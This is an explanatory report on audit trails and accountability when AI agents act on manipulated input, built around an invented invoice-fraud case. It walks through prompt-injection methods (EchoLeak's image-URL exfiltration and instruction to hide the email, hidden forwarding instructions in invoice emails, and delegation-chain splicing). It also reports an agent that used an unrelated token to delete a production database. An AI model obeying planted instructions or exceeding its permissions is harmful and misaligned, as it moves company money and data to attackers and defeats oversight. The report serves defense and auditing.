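# Accountability and audit trails when an AI agent acts on manipulated input in a company's workflow

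## How manipulated input leads an AI agent to act for a company

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Companies use agents to sort email, match invoices to orders, update vendor records and prepare payments. These agents constantly read material from outsiders, some of whom write it to change what the agent does. When they succeed, the agent sends out money or data under the company's own permissions, and the transaction looks ordinary in most of the company's systems.

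After an agent acts on manipulated input, somebody has to work out what happened and who is accountable. The main evidence is the audit trail, which is the preserved, ordered record of what the agent received, what it requested, what its permissions allowed and what it did. Companies have long kept such records for employees and conventional software. Agents are harder to investigate because part of the reason for an agent's action can be in a document that nobody at the company wrote and that no employee could fully see.

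*Manipulated input* is content that an outsider has altered or planted to change an agent's behavior. It can mislead the agent with false facts or give it instructions. An *indirect prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads as data, such as an invoice or a web page. The attacker never types anything into the agent and only has to leave text where the agent will find it. The danger is greatest when the agent can take *high-impact actions*, which are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and disclosures.

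### Tool calls and the single stream of text

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a *tool call*, a structured request to another program, such as "send this payment", with the vendor, account and amount filled in. Software around the model applies any limits the company has set, then passes the request to the accounting system or the mail server with the necessary credentials. The result comes back as text, which the model uses to produce the next request, and this repeats until the task is done.

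The agent uses credentials that belong to the company or to the employee it works for, so an accounting system receives a valid request from a valid account. The request doesn't show whether an employee wanted the action or a sentence in a stranger's PDF prompted it.

The model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and the contents of every document the agent has opened so far. Developers label these parts and train models to give less weight to commands that appear in documents. But the labels are also text in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow such commands, so a carefully worded one can still succeed.

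Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, point out that natural language has no strict format that a program could check, so the defenses that work for databases do not carry over. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, described the problem to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*: "Imagine a person that does everything he reads." Gruss thought a lasting fix would require either models that better distinguish instructions from data or mandatory guardrails in the applications around them.

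### The invoice case

An invented case makes the problem concrete. It has seven events:

- E1: A finance controller gives an agent the day's invoices.
- E2: The agent reads an $88,000 invoice that contains hidden instructions.
- E3: The agent reads the record of the vendor, the firm named on the invoice.
- E4: The agent replaces the vendor's bank account in that record with the attacker's.
- E5: The agent asks for approval of the payment, with a summary that omits the change.
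- E6: The controller approves.
- E7: The agent submits the payment.

The *controller* started the run and approved its result. The *deploying company*, which runs the agent in its own workflow, gave the agent permission to edit vendor records and is the first to lose money. A *model developer* trained the language model, and an *agent supplier* built the product around it, including the approval screen that the controller saw at E5. Sometimes one firm is both developer and supplier. The *vendor* did nothing, and if the bill was genuine, it is still owed $88,000. The *bank* received a correctly authenticated payment order. The *attacker* had no login on any of the company's systems and had only an address to which companies send invoices.

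The controller did approve the payment at E6, but that approval covered only what the summary contained. The agent had already changed the vendor's record at E4 without asking anyone. If the controller had refused the payment, the attacker's account would still have been in the record, and the next genuine invoice could have been paid to it.

### Three causes of the same payment

After E7, the bank's log contains a date, an amount, the company's credentials and the receiving account. At least three sequences of events could have produced that entry.

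One way is through a *planted instruction*, as in the case described, where the invoice contains a command to change the account and the agent carries it out.

Another is a *false fact*. The invoice contains no command, but it lists the attacker's account number in place of the vendor's, perhaps with a note that the vendor has moved to a new bank. The agent compares the invoice with the record at E3, finds a mismatch, and changes the record to match the invoice, as a diligent but trusting clerk would. Criminals already deceive people this way on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and pressed accounts-payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. Each email included a fabricated invoice and a forwarded thread between the supposed executive and ServiceNow, a business-software company that the attackers also impersonated.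 According to *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026), researchers found the campaign in early August, and about 88% of its targets were American. The attackers wrote this elaborate false story for human readers, but an agent processing the same mailbox would have received it too.

Attackers can also aim false evidence at software alone. Sublime Security, an email-security company, has described malicious messages in which the attacker included text copied from a harmless newsletter so that an AI-based mail filter would judge the whole message harmless. The copied text adds harmless content to what the filter evaluates, but it contains no instructions.

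The remaining possibility is the *agent's own error*. Suppose the $88,000 invoice is genuine, but the agent copies the account number from the wrong document in the day's batch, which happens to be a small bill from the attacker. The money still goes to the attacker's account, though nobody manipulated anything.

These histories call for different fixes. Stripping hidden text from invoices would stop many planted instructions but not a forged account number in visible text. Phoning the vendor before any change of bank details would catch all three, if somebody calls before E7 and uses a number that did not come from the invoice. The histories also differ in who may be responsible. If no outsider was behind the error, there is no attacker to pursue, and attention turns to the product and how the company set it up.

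Manipulation attempts and agent errors can overlap. An agent may ignore an instruction planted in an invoice, then make a wrong payment through its own mistake. Finding hidden text in the file therefore shows that someone attempted manipulation, but not that the attempt caused the payment. To test this, investigators may need a counterfactual rerun (repeating the agent's run without the suspect text) to see whether it still makes the payment.

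### The confused deputy

An AI agent in this position is what computer security calls a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate permissions that someone without those permissions gets to misuse them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the pattern in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

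In the invoice case, the agent is the deputy. The attacker could not edit the vendor's record, so they supplied text that led the agent to use its own permission to edit it. Stricter permission checks at E4 would not have helped, because the agent was allowed to edit vendor records. Nothing connected that permission to a person at the company who wanted it used in that way.

An attacker can also confuse a deputy without hidden text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the firm Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser-extension assistant. The assistant waited for a user's click before it ran one of its nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high in severity,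 and as critical for users who had turned on a mode in which the assistant acts without asking. The attack needed no persuasive wording, because the assistant accepted a signal of consent that someone other than the user could produce. The approval at E6 has a related weakness. The controller did make that click, but the attacker had shaped what the controller saw beforehand.

### Accountability, auditability and liability

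People often confuse accountability, auditability and liability when they discuss such incidents. *Accountability* is the ability to determine whether people and systems followed the rules and who must answer for a breach. A system is *auditable* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm.

If the deploying company kept only its payment log and the record of the controller's click, it could prove little more than that the controller approved $88,000. Anyone trying to assign responsibility would probably blame the controller, because no one else is named in the records.

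If the company had kept good evidence of all seven events, it could establish that the controller approved a summary that left out the decisive fact. Whether the controller broke a rule would depend on company policy. If the policy told controllers to open the vendor's record before approving, the controller breached it. If it told them to rely on the summary, the failure lies with whoever chose that policy or designed that summary. If the company never wrote a rule for this, good evidence would not make up for the missing rule.

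Contracts and law determine who is liable for a loss, and they may assign it to a party that did nothing wrong. A company may still owe the vendor $88,000 even if every employee followed every rule. An employee may also break a rule without causing anyone a loss.

### EchoLeak: a demonstration against a real product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported that an outsider could make it leak those files by sending the user a single email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open a link or an attachment. Ravia (2025) named the flaw EchoLeak in Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, and warned that the technique might work against other assistants that retrieve documents in the same way.

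Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public material, without reproducing it. The attacker's email was worded like a normal business request to its human recipient, which got it past a Microsoft filter trained to catch instructions aimed at the AI. Later, the user asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed the format used for this one. The user's program then requested the image automatically, which sent the address, and the sensitive details in it, to the attacker. A final safeguard was supposed to block requests to unknown sites, but the attacker had routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the safeguard allowed.

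The email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the user saw a reply with what looked like a broken image and no trace of an outside source. Reddy and Gujral group this step with failures of logging and monitoring. It is a real example of the problem in E5, where the summary leaves out the changed bank account. In both cases, the attacker's text also controls what the human learns about it. A company that relies on an agent's own description of its work when investigating is therefore using evidence that the attacker can change.

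Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft, among other changes, began to strip the links and embedded images in question from incoming outside content and reportedly added options to keep Copilot away from external messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak showed that the attack worked on a commercial product with several layers of defense, though Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

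The same paper describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research feature connected to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no publicly known victims. The outgoing request came from the AI service's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might have recorded nothing. Some of the evidence about a company's agent may therefore exist only at its supplier.

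### The invoice campaign of October 2026

Criminals have since begun trying the method on finance departments. Sublime Security describes one such campaign in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, a report listed under October 26, 2026 on its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Trent (2026) relays the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. On October 22, Sublime observed emails, mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target company's founders or chief executives and added fake reply chains and an expiring 10% discount.

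Besides this material for human readers, the emails contained an instruction that mail programs do not display but that software reading the raw message can pick up. It told any agent to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address at the target company that looked like part of accounts payable. This was likely meant to make the fraudulent invoice arrive as internal mail, in a queue where staff or software expect invoices. The real attackers asked for less than the invented one, since they did not request a payment or a change of bank details. That was perhaps shrewder, because many companies would let an agent forward an email without approval.

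No agent is known to have obeyed the hidden instructions. Trent reports that when Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it. None forwarded an email, but a test of how models summarize a message is weak evidence of what an agent with a working "forward" tool would do.

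(Readers who consult Sublime's pages should know that its vocabulary differs from the usual one. Sublime Security uses "direct" for hidden text that tells an agent to act, and "indirect" for text that misleads a security filter.)

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), published on October 7, reports an example from Barracuda, another security company, that is closer in content to the invoice case. An invoice email contained hidden text instructing the AI that summarized it to add a fake priority item, a change to the vendor's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire the money to the attacker. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes. That advice is sound only if the approver sees something other than the AI's summary, which this attack corrupts.

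Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) puts the number of confirmed victims at a handful. The true number is probably higher, because a company that keeps no record of what its agent read would see only a payment to the wrong account after a suspicious invoice, and would most likely file it as ordinary invoice fraud.

### How often the attacks succeed

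*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an independent test from July 2026 by the security company Zscaler. Zscaler had found a web page, disguised as documentation for a programming library, that contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. It built its own agent and ran it against the page in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with 26 different language models. The agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

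The figure of four in 26, about 15%, is a share of models, not the chance that a given attack works. Mascellino doesn't say how many attempts were made on each model, so a model that resisted might have failed on a later try. The setting also differs from a finance department because the sum was trivial and an agent doing a programming task may have fewer checks around it than one that pays invoices. The result does show that some models available in mid-2026 would spend money because of text on a web page.

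In Zscaler's other test, a fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, contained hidden text instructing agents to treat the site as the authoritative one. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference, the fake fooled none of the models tested. An agent could check an invoice against the vendor's existing record in the same way. In the invented case, the agent had that record at E3, but the company had also allowed it to overwrite the record at E4.

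Even if each malicious invoice is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does grows with the number received. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In an invented example, an agent obeys one hidden instruction in 200, and the company receives 200 such invoices in a year. The chance of at least one success is then about 63%. Halving the agent's rate of obeying lowers it only to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sends the same failed text 200 times may fail every time, while one who varies the wording and learns from the results will have a better chance than the formula gives.

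Sublime, which sells a defense against prompt injection, tells customers that no complete technical solution exists and that they should treat the attacks as a risk to manage. A company that gives an agent access to payments should expect that an injected instruction will eventually get through. It has to decide in advance what to record, because an agent's input is hard to recover after the run ends.

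## Proving whose authority the agent used

If the bank asks who ordered the $88,000 payment at E7, the deploying company will look first in its payment system. The answer it finds there depends on how someone set up the agent's access, probably months before the attack.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The easiest method is to let the agent use the controller's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, calls this *impersonation*. The agent is indistinguishable from the controller when it uses the controller's rights, so the log shows both the change of bank account at E4 and the payment at E7 as the controller's actions. An auditor with only those two entries would see a controller who replaced a vendor's account number and then sent $88,000 to the new account, which looks like embezzlement.

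The company can instead create a *service account*, a login for software, and let several automated jobs share it. The log then names the account but no person, and a nightly script and two other agents may use the same account. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, warns that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make an agent's actions hard to attribute. She recommends giving each agent a unique identity and a named owner, and recording who approved it.

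An agent with its own identity can act on behalf of a named person, an arrangement that Jones and colleagues call *delegation*. The payment system then receives both names and can log both. With invented account names, the three arrangements leave these entries at E7:

| Arrangement | Person in the log | Software in the log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's login | the controller | none | Whether the controller or a program made the payment |
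| Shared service account | none | "ap-automation" | Which program acted, and for whom |
| Agent's own identity | the controller | "invoice-agent-07" | Whether the controller wanted this payment |

The table assumes that the payment system records everything it receives, but it may not. If the system keeps only the person's name, a careful delegation looks like impersonation. Even a borrowed token, however, may include an identifier for the program that requested it, and the server that issued the token may have its own log. Investigators who find only the controller's name at E7 should therefore check the login server before they accuse the controller.

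### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without that person's password. The program presents a *token*, a piece of data, usually signed, that states who may do what. RFC 8693 describes how a program trades the tokens it has for a new one suited to the next system. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The controller logs in at E1, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the controller. This is the *subject token*.
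2. The agent obtains a token for its own identity, the *actor token*.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens. It asks for a new token that works at the payment system and has a particular *scope*, meaning a list of permitted kinds of action.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules. The subject token can contain a "may_act" entry that lists who may act for the controller, and the server can refuse any agent that the entry leaves out.
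5. The server issues the new token, which the agent presents to the payment system at E7.

The contents of that token might look like this (all values are invented):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "controller@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" },
  "scope": "payments:submit",
  "iat": 1796461800,
  "exp": 1796462100
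}
```

The "sub" entry identifies the subject, the person for whom the agent acts. The "act" entry identifies the actor, here the agent. The "iss" and "aud" entries identify the issuing server and the intended recipient. The last two entries are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970, and show that this token lasts five minutes. Tokens in the standard's examples last between one minute and one hour.

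The standard makes the actor token optional, and an agent that sends only the subject token can get back a token that lets it impersonate the controller. Even when the agent sends both, the server decides whether the new token names both the agent and the controller. A company therefore can't show that its records identify the agent just by saying it uses token exchange.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the controller became suspicious after E6 and the company cancelled the controller's login, the agent's token might keep working until it expired. Short token lifetimes limit this damage but do little against manipulated input, because the agent might need only seconds to get from the invoice at E2 to the summary at E5, and it can request a fresh token for the payment once the controller has approved.

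### Where the chain breaks

If the invoice agent hands the job of submitting the payment to a separate payment agent, which carries out E7, the company needs a *delegation chain*, the recorded line of authority from a person through one or more agents to an action. RFC 8693 allows for this by nesting one "act" entry inside another. The outermost entry identifies the agent now acting, and the inner entries identify the agents that acted earlier.

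Under the standard, the payment system must consider only the token's main entries and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The system therefore cannot refuse the payment on the grounds that the job came from an agent that reads mail from strangers, even if the token records that origin.

The history may not survive. If the invoice agent passes the job along in an ordinary message and the payment agent uses its own service account, the chain goes back no further than the payment agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain across several exchanges, and proposes six alternative formats. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026)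 finds no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to mark whether the actor is an agent, a person or some other program. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that lapse after six months unless renewed. Companies that connect agents from several suppliers can't yet assume that the chain will arrive intact.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned write-up on a standards mailing list, describes how an attacker might also forge a chain from genuine pieces. In the invoice case, suppose an attacker has taken complete control of the invoice agent and obtained a credential belonging to the company's payroll agent. The invoice agent sends the server the controller's token together with the payroll agent's credential. The server finds both valid and issues a properly signed token, which falsely shows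 that the invoice agent passed the controller's job to the payroll agent. An investigator who trusted that token would question the owner of the wrong agent.

The write-up is a weak source because its author worked with two AI models and derived the attack from the text of the standard. The attack also requires much more than text hidden in an invoice. But the attack's main premise is easy to confirm in RFC 8693, which does not require a separate signature for each step in the chain. The write-up recommends that companies use "may_act" lists, keep their own record of every hand-off on a server, and compare incoming chains with that record. The record would help investigators even if nobody attempts a splice.

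A hand-off should also never give the receiving agent more authority than the sender had. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, enforces this by requiring a delegated permission to be no wider than the original. If permissions grew at any step in a chain of hand-offs, something went wrong at that step.

### What a valid token leaves open

If everything so far works, the log at E7 records the controller, the right agent, an intact chain and an unexpired token. The company can then prove that the agent had permission to submit payments for the controller, but not yet that the controller wanted this payment.

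*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the fullest designs for this kind of proof. It adds two tokens to a person's ordinary login token. One identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The other is a delegation token, which the person signs. It refers to the login token and the agent's token, and sets an expiry time and limits on what the agent may do. An outside service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions. All three would be true at E7. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal, but "pay the day's invoices" would describe the fraudulent payment as well as the genuine ones.

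South and colleagues advise against relying on plain-language instructions to limit an agent, because an attacker may deceive it. They would start with structured permissions for particular resources, such as files or databases, which ordinary software can enforce whatever the model has read. In the invoice case, E4 would have failed if the company had let the agent read vendor records but not edit them. But a company that wants its agent to update vendor records has to grant that permission, and then the attacker can use it too.

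Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the missing check *per-call authorization*. It determines whether the agent may make a particular change, with a particular account number, for a particular person. A *capability gate* only determines which tools the agent has, for example whether it can change payout accounts. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three had capability gates. By default, none checked the values in a tool call against a policy and blocked the call if the check failed, so the agent's builder has to add this.

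His demonstration resembles E4. In place of a deceived model's output, he gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out in a simulated payment system. His own checker, ScopeGate, rejected the identical call because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also enforces a maximum amount, requires an identifier that guards against repeated payments, and rejects calls whenever it encounters an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that received the reason for each rejection. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. These are one researcher's tests of his own tool, and he presents them as evidence about those attacks only.

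The verified list has to come from a source that the model cannot influence. In the invoice case, the obvious source is the company's vendor records, but the agent edited one of them at E4. A check at E7 that compared the payment with the vendor's record would have found a match. For ScopeGate to stop the payment, the company would have to keep the verified accounts separately or apply the check to the edit at E4.

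Even then, the check enforces the company's rules, not the controller's wishes. If the attacker had sent a fake invoice in a real vendor's name without changing the vendor's account details, the company would have paid a verified account, within the limit, for goods nobody ordered.

### PocketOS: real authority without an attacker

A valid token can produce an unwanted result even when nobody manipulates the agent. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with the backups stored in the same place. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. On its own initiative, it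 tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

The agent had no credential for deleting the volume, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave access to the rest of Railway's programming interface, including the command to delete a volume. The agent sent that command, and Railway's system carried it out without a confirmation step. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

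Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which agrees on the main facts. The request was authenticated, and Railway's interface treated it like one from any deployment script. The companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all and that each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required.

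Railway's records attributed the deletion to PocketOS, which was correct in that PocketOS's own token authorized it. But Crane had made the token for domains, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion. It would also have been better evidence, because its scope would have recorded what Crane meant to allow. Giving the agent its own identity would have done less to prevent the deletion, since the agent used somebody else's credential, but a rule tying each token to one program could have stopped the agent from using this token.

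When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. He presents this as a confession on the record, but it is weaker evidence than that because a model can generate a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is accurate. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, advise that the software around the model should write the audit records. Railway's record of the request is far more reliable, although it can't show why the agent sent it.

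Crane wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that by April 30 both companies said Railway had restored it. Railway also changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, a delay that the dashboard people use already had (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). A similar delay before a changed bank account takes effect would give a company time to phone the vendor between E4 and E7.

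### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have tried to record the customer's intention more accurately with *mandates*, signed records of what a person authorized an agent to buy. The best-known design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, whose current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Its mandates rely on *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint.

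In AP2's simpler mode, the customer is present. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs a record of the final order. The customer then approves a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the firms that handle the money. Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed order, so nobody can attach the approval to another order without detection. The merchant and the payment firm return receipts. In a later dispute, anyone with the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes to check that the documents belong together.

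A customer who will be absent during the purchase first approves *open* mandates, which set limits such as a maximum price and contain the agent's public key. The agent later uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for a specific purchase. The merchant and payment firms check that the purchase stays within the customer's limits.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that the shopping agent itself may attack the transaction. The customer therefore approves the transaction on a screen, called the *trusted surface*, that must run without a language model. The agent still prepares the mandate, but the customer sees the mandate itself rather than the agent's description of it. The proof still depends partly on trust in this screen, because in some set-ups the company that provides the agent, not the customer, holds the signing key. The current version of AP2 does not cover hand-offs from one agent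 to another.

The signatures protect a purchase only once somebody signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which attacked a shopping agent built on AP2's first version, found that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what the agent executes but does not constrain how the agent chooses it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment, and built working demonstrations that covered all eight. No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so they attacked one they had built themselves. An attacker could often get a valid signature on a purchase the customer had not intended by changing what the agent read beforehand, without forging a mandate.

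Would mandates have stopped E7? AP2 covers purchases from merchants, so the company would first have to adapt it to vendor invoices, and the answer depends on how it did so:

- If the controller signed a mandate with the vendor's name and the amount, the payment would go through. E4 happened before the signature, and the mandate would faithfully protect an order to pay "the vendor" at the attacker's account.
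- If the trusted surface displayed the full account number, the controller would have a chance to notice. Few people know their vendors' account numbers by heart, so the screen would also have to display the old number or a warning about the change.
- If the controller had signed limits in advance that listed the permitted accounts, and the company kept that list away from the agent, the payment system would reject the attacker's account.
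- If the vendor had to sign each invoice with a key that the company already knew, an attacker without that key could not get a fake invoice accepted in the first place.

None of these would undo E4, because a payment mandate does not cover edits to a vendor's record.

The payments industry has started to build on these ideas. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), a standards group for logins, announced work on shared specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International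 have a joint "Know-Your-Agent" project, which The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes as common standards for identifying and verifying shopping agents. That would help establish which agent made a purchase, but a verified agent can still have been deceived.

These projects are mostly about consumers paying by card or digital wallet. *Provable Authority* (2026) is closer to what a finance department needs. It proposes to check agents against the same record of authority that a company keeps for its employees, including limits on single payments and on running totals. Only an agent that passed the check would receive a credential, which would be valid for one transaction. This would prevent an agent from exceeding the controller's authority, but an $88,000 payment might well be within that authority, and the controller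 was about to approve it anyway.

### Human approval as evidence

Unlike a token, the controller's click at E6 seems to show a human decision about this specific payment. But it is good evidence only if the company can establish what the controller saw and which action the click authorized.

To establish what the controller saw, the company has to save the approval screen as it appeared at the time, because a screen rebuilt later from current data may reflect further changes to the vendor's record. The saved screen from E5 would show an amount and a vendor's name, and nothing about a new bank account. If the company saved only the words "approved by controller" and a time, the controller would have no record that the screen omitted the new account, which is their best defense.

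To establish which action the click authorized, the company needs *evidence binding*, a preserved link between an identifier in the record and the exact item it names. Approval 4471 (an invented number), for example, should link to one specific tool call, with its vendor, amount and receiving account. The software can store a hash of these details at E6, recompute it from the actual request at E7 and block the payment if the two hashes differ. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) draws on the same principle that an authorization should be an object whose limits others can check independently, rather than an informal statement that someone approved.

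The approval must also expire after use. *Agent libOS* issues a separate, single-use permission for an exact action rather than treating a click or a typed "yes" as general permission to act. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording how many times an agent has used each approval, which would expose a second payment under number 4471. Current practice is far from this. They cite a study in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a monitoring program and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Such logs can't show whether an approval came before or after the action.

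The invoice case would pass the binding test and still end in a loss. By E6 the attacker's account number was already in the vendor's record, so the hash at E6 would include it and the hash at E7 would match. Binding catches changes made between approval and payment, but this attacker made the change before the agent asked for approval. The controller would have approved that exact payment without seeing the account number, its most important detail.

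The company therefore has to show the approver the details that the approval is bound to. Ordinary code, not a language model, should build the screen from the pending payment and the history of the vendor's record. In the invented case, the screen could show that the invoice agent had changed the receiving account that morning, along with the old and new numbers. The company should also ask for a separate approval at E4, because changing bank details is itself a high-impact action. The click must come from a person. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome show that software can fake a person's approval.

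South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face constant approval requests grant them without a proper review. But if the system asks too rarely, critical actions go through without review. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for unusual or sensitive ones.

It is hard to tell from an approval rate alone whether reviews work. Suppose a controller receives 1,000 requests in a month, four of them fraudulent, and approves 998. Almost all the requests deserved approval, so the 99.8% approval rate is not itself a sign of carelessness. It matters more that two of the four frauds got through. A company seldom knows how many frauds it missed, so it would have to measure this with harmless test requests, some containing a changed account number. The results would also be useful evidence after a real incident. If most of the company's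 controllers missed the change on the same screen, it would be hard to argue that the controller involved in the incident was unusually negligent.

### Blaming the nearest human

After E7, the controller is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A person in this position takes the blame for a failure of an automated system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the public blame fell on the operators, whose machines had given them confusing information.

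The controller fits this description closely. The company's configuration let the agent edit bank details, the agent supplier designed the approval screen, and the attacker influenced what appeared on it. But the only human name in the log is the controller's, next to the word "approved". An approval step can make this worse if a company adds it mainly to have someone to hold responsible.

Approval can still work when the approver has a way to check the request. A controller may know that the vendor has used the same bank for ten years, or may call the vendor to confirm the change, and a signature check can do neither. Elish's argument applies to people who have responsibility without real control, and a company can give its approvers control: independent information, enough time, and the freedom to refuse without having to justify a late payment. Whether it did is a question of fact, and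 the saved screen from E5 is the best place to start. If the screen displayed both account numbers and a warning, the controller had a fair chance to stop the payment and shares responsibility for it. If it displayed a familiar vendor and the expected amount, the click proves very little about the controller, whatever legal effect it may have for the company.

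## What the audit trail must record

An auditor needs more evidence than the screen the controller saw at E5. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divide a complete verdict on an agent's conduct into five parts: the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record against tampering. Each part requires its own kind of evidence, and the paper turns these requirements into five dimensions of auditability.

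### The five dimensions

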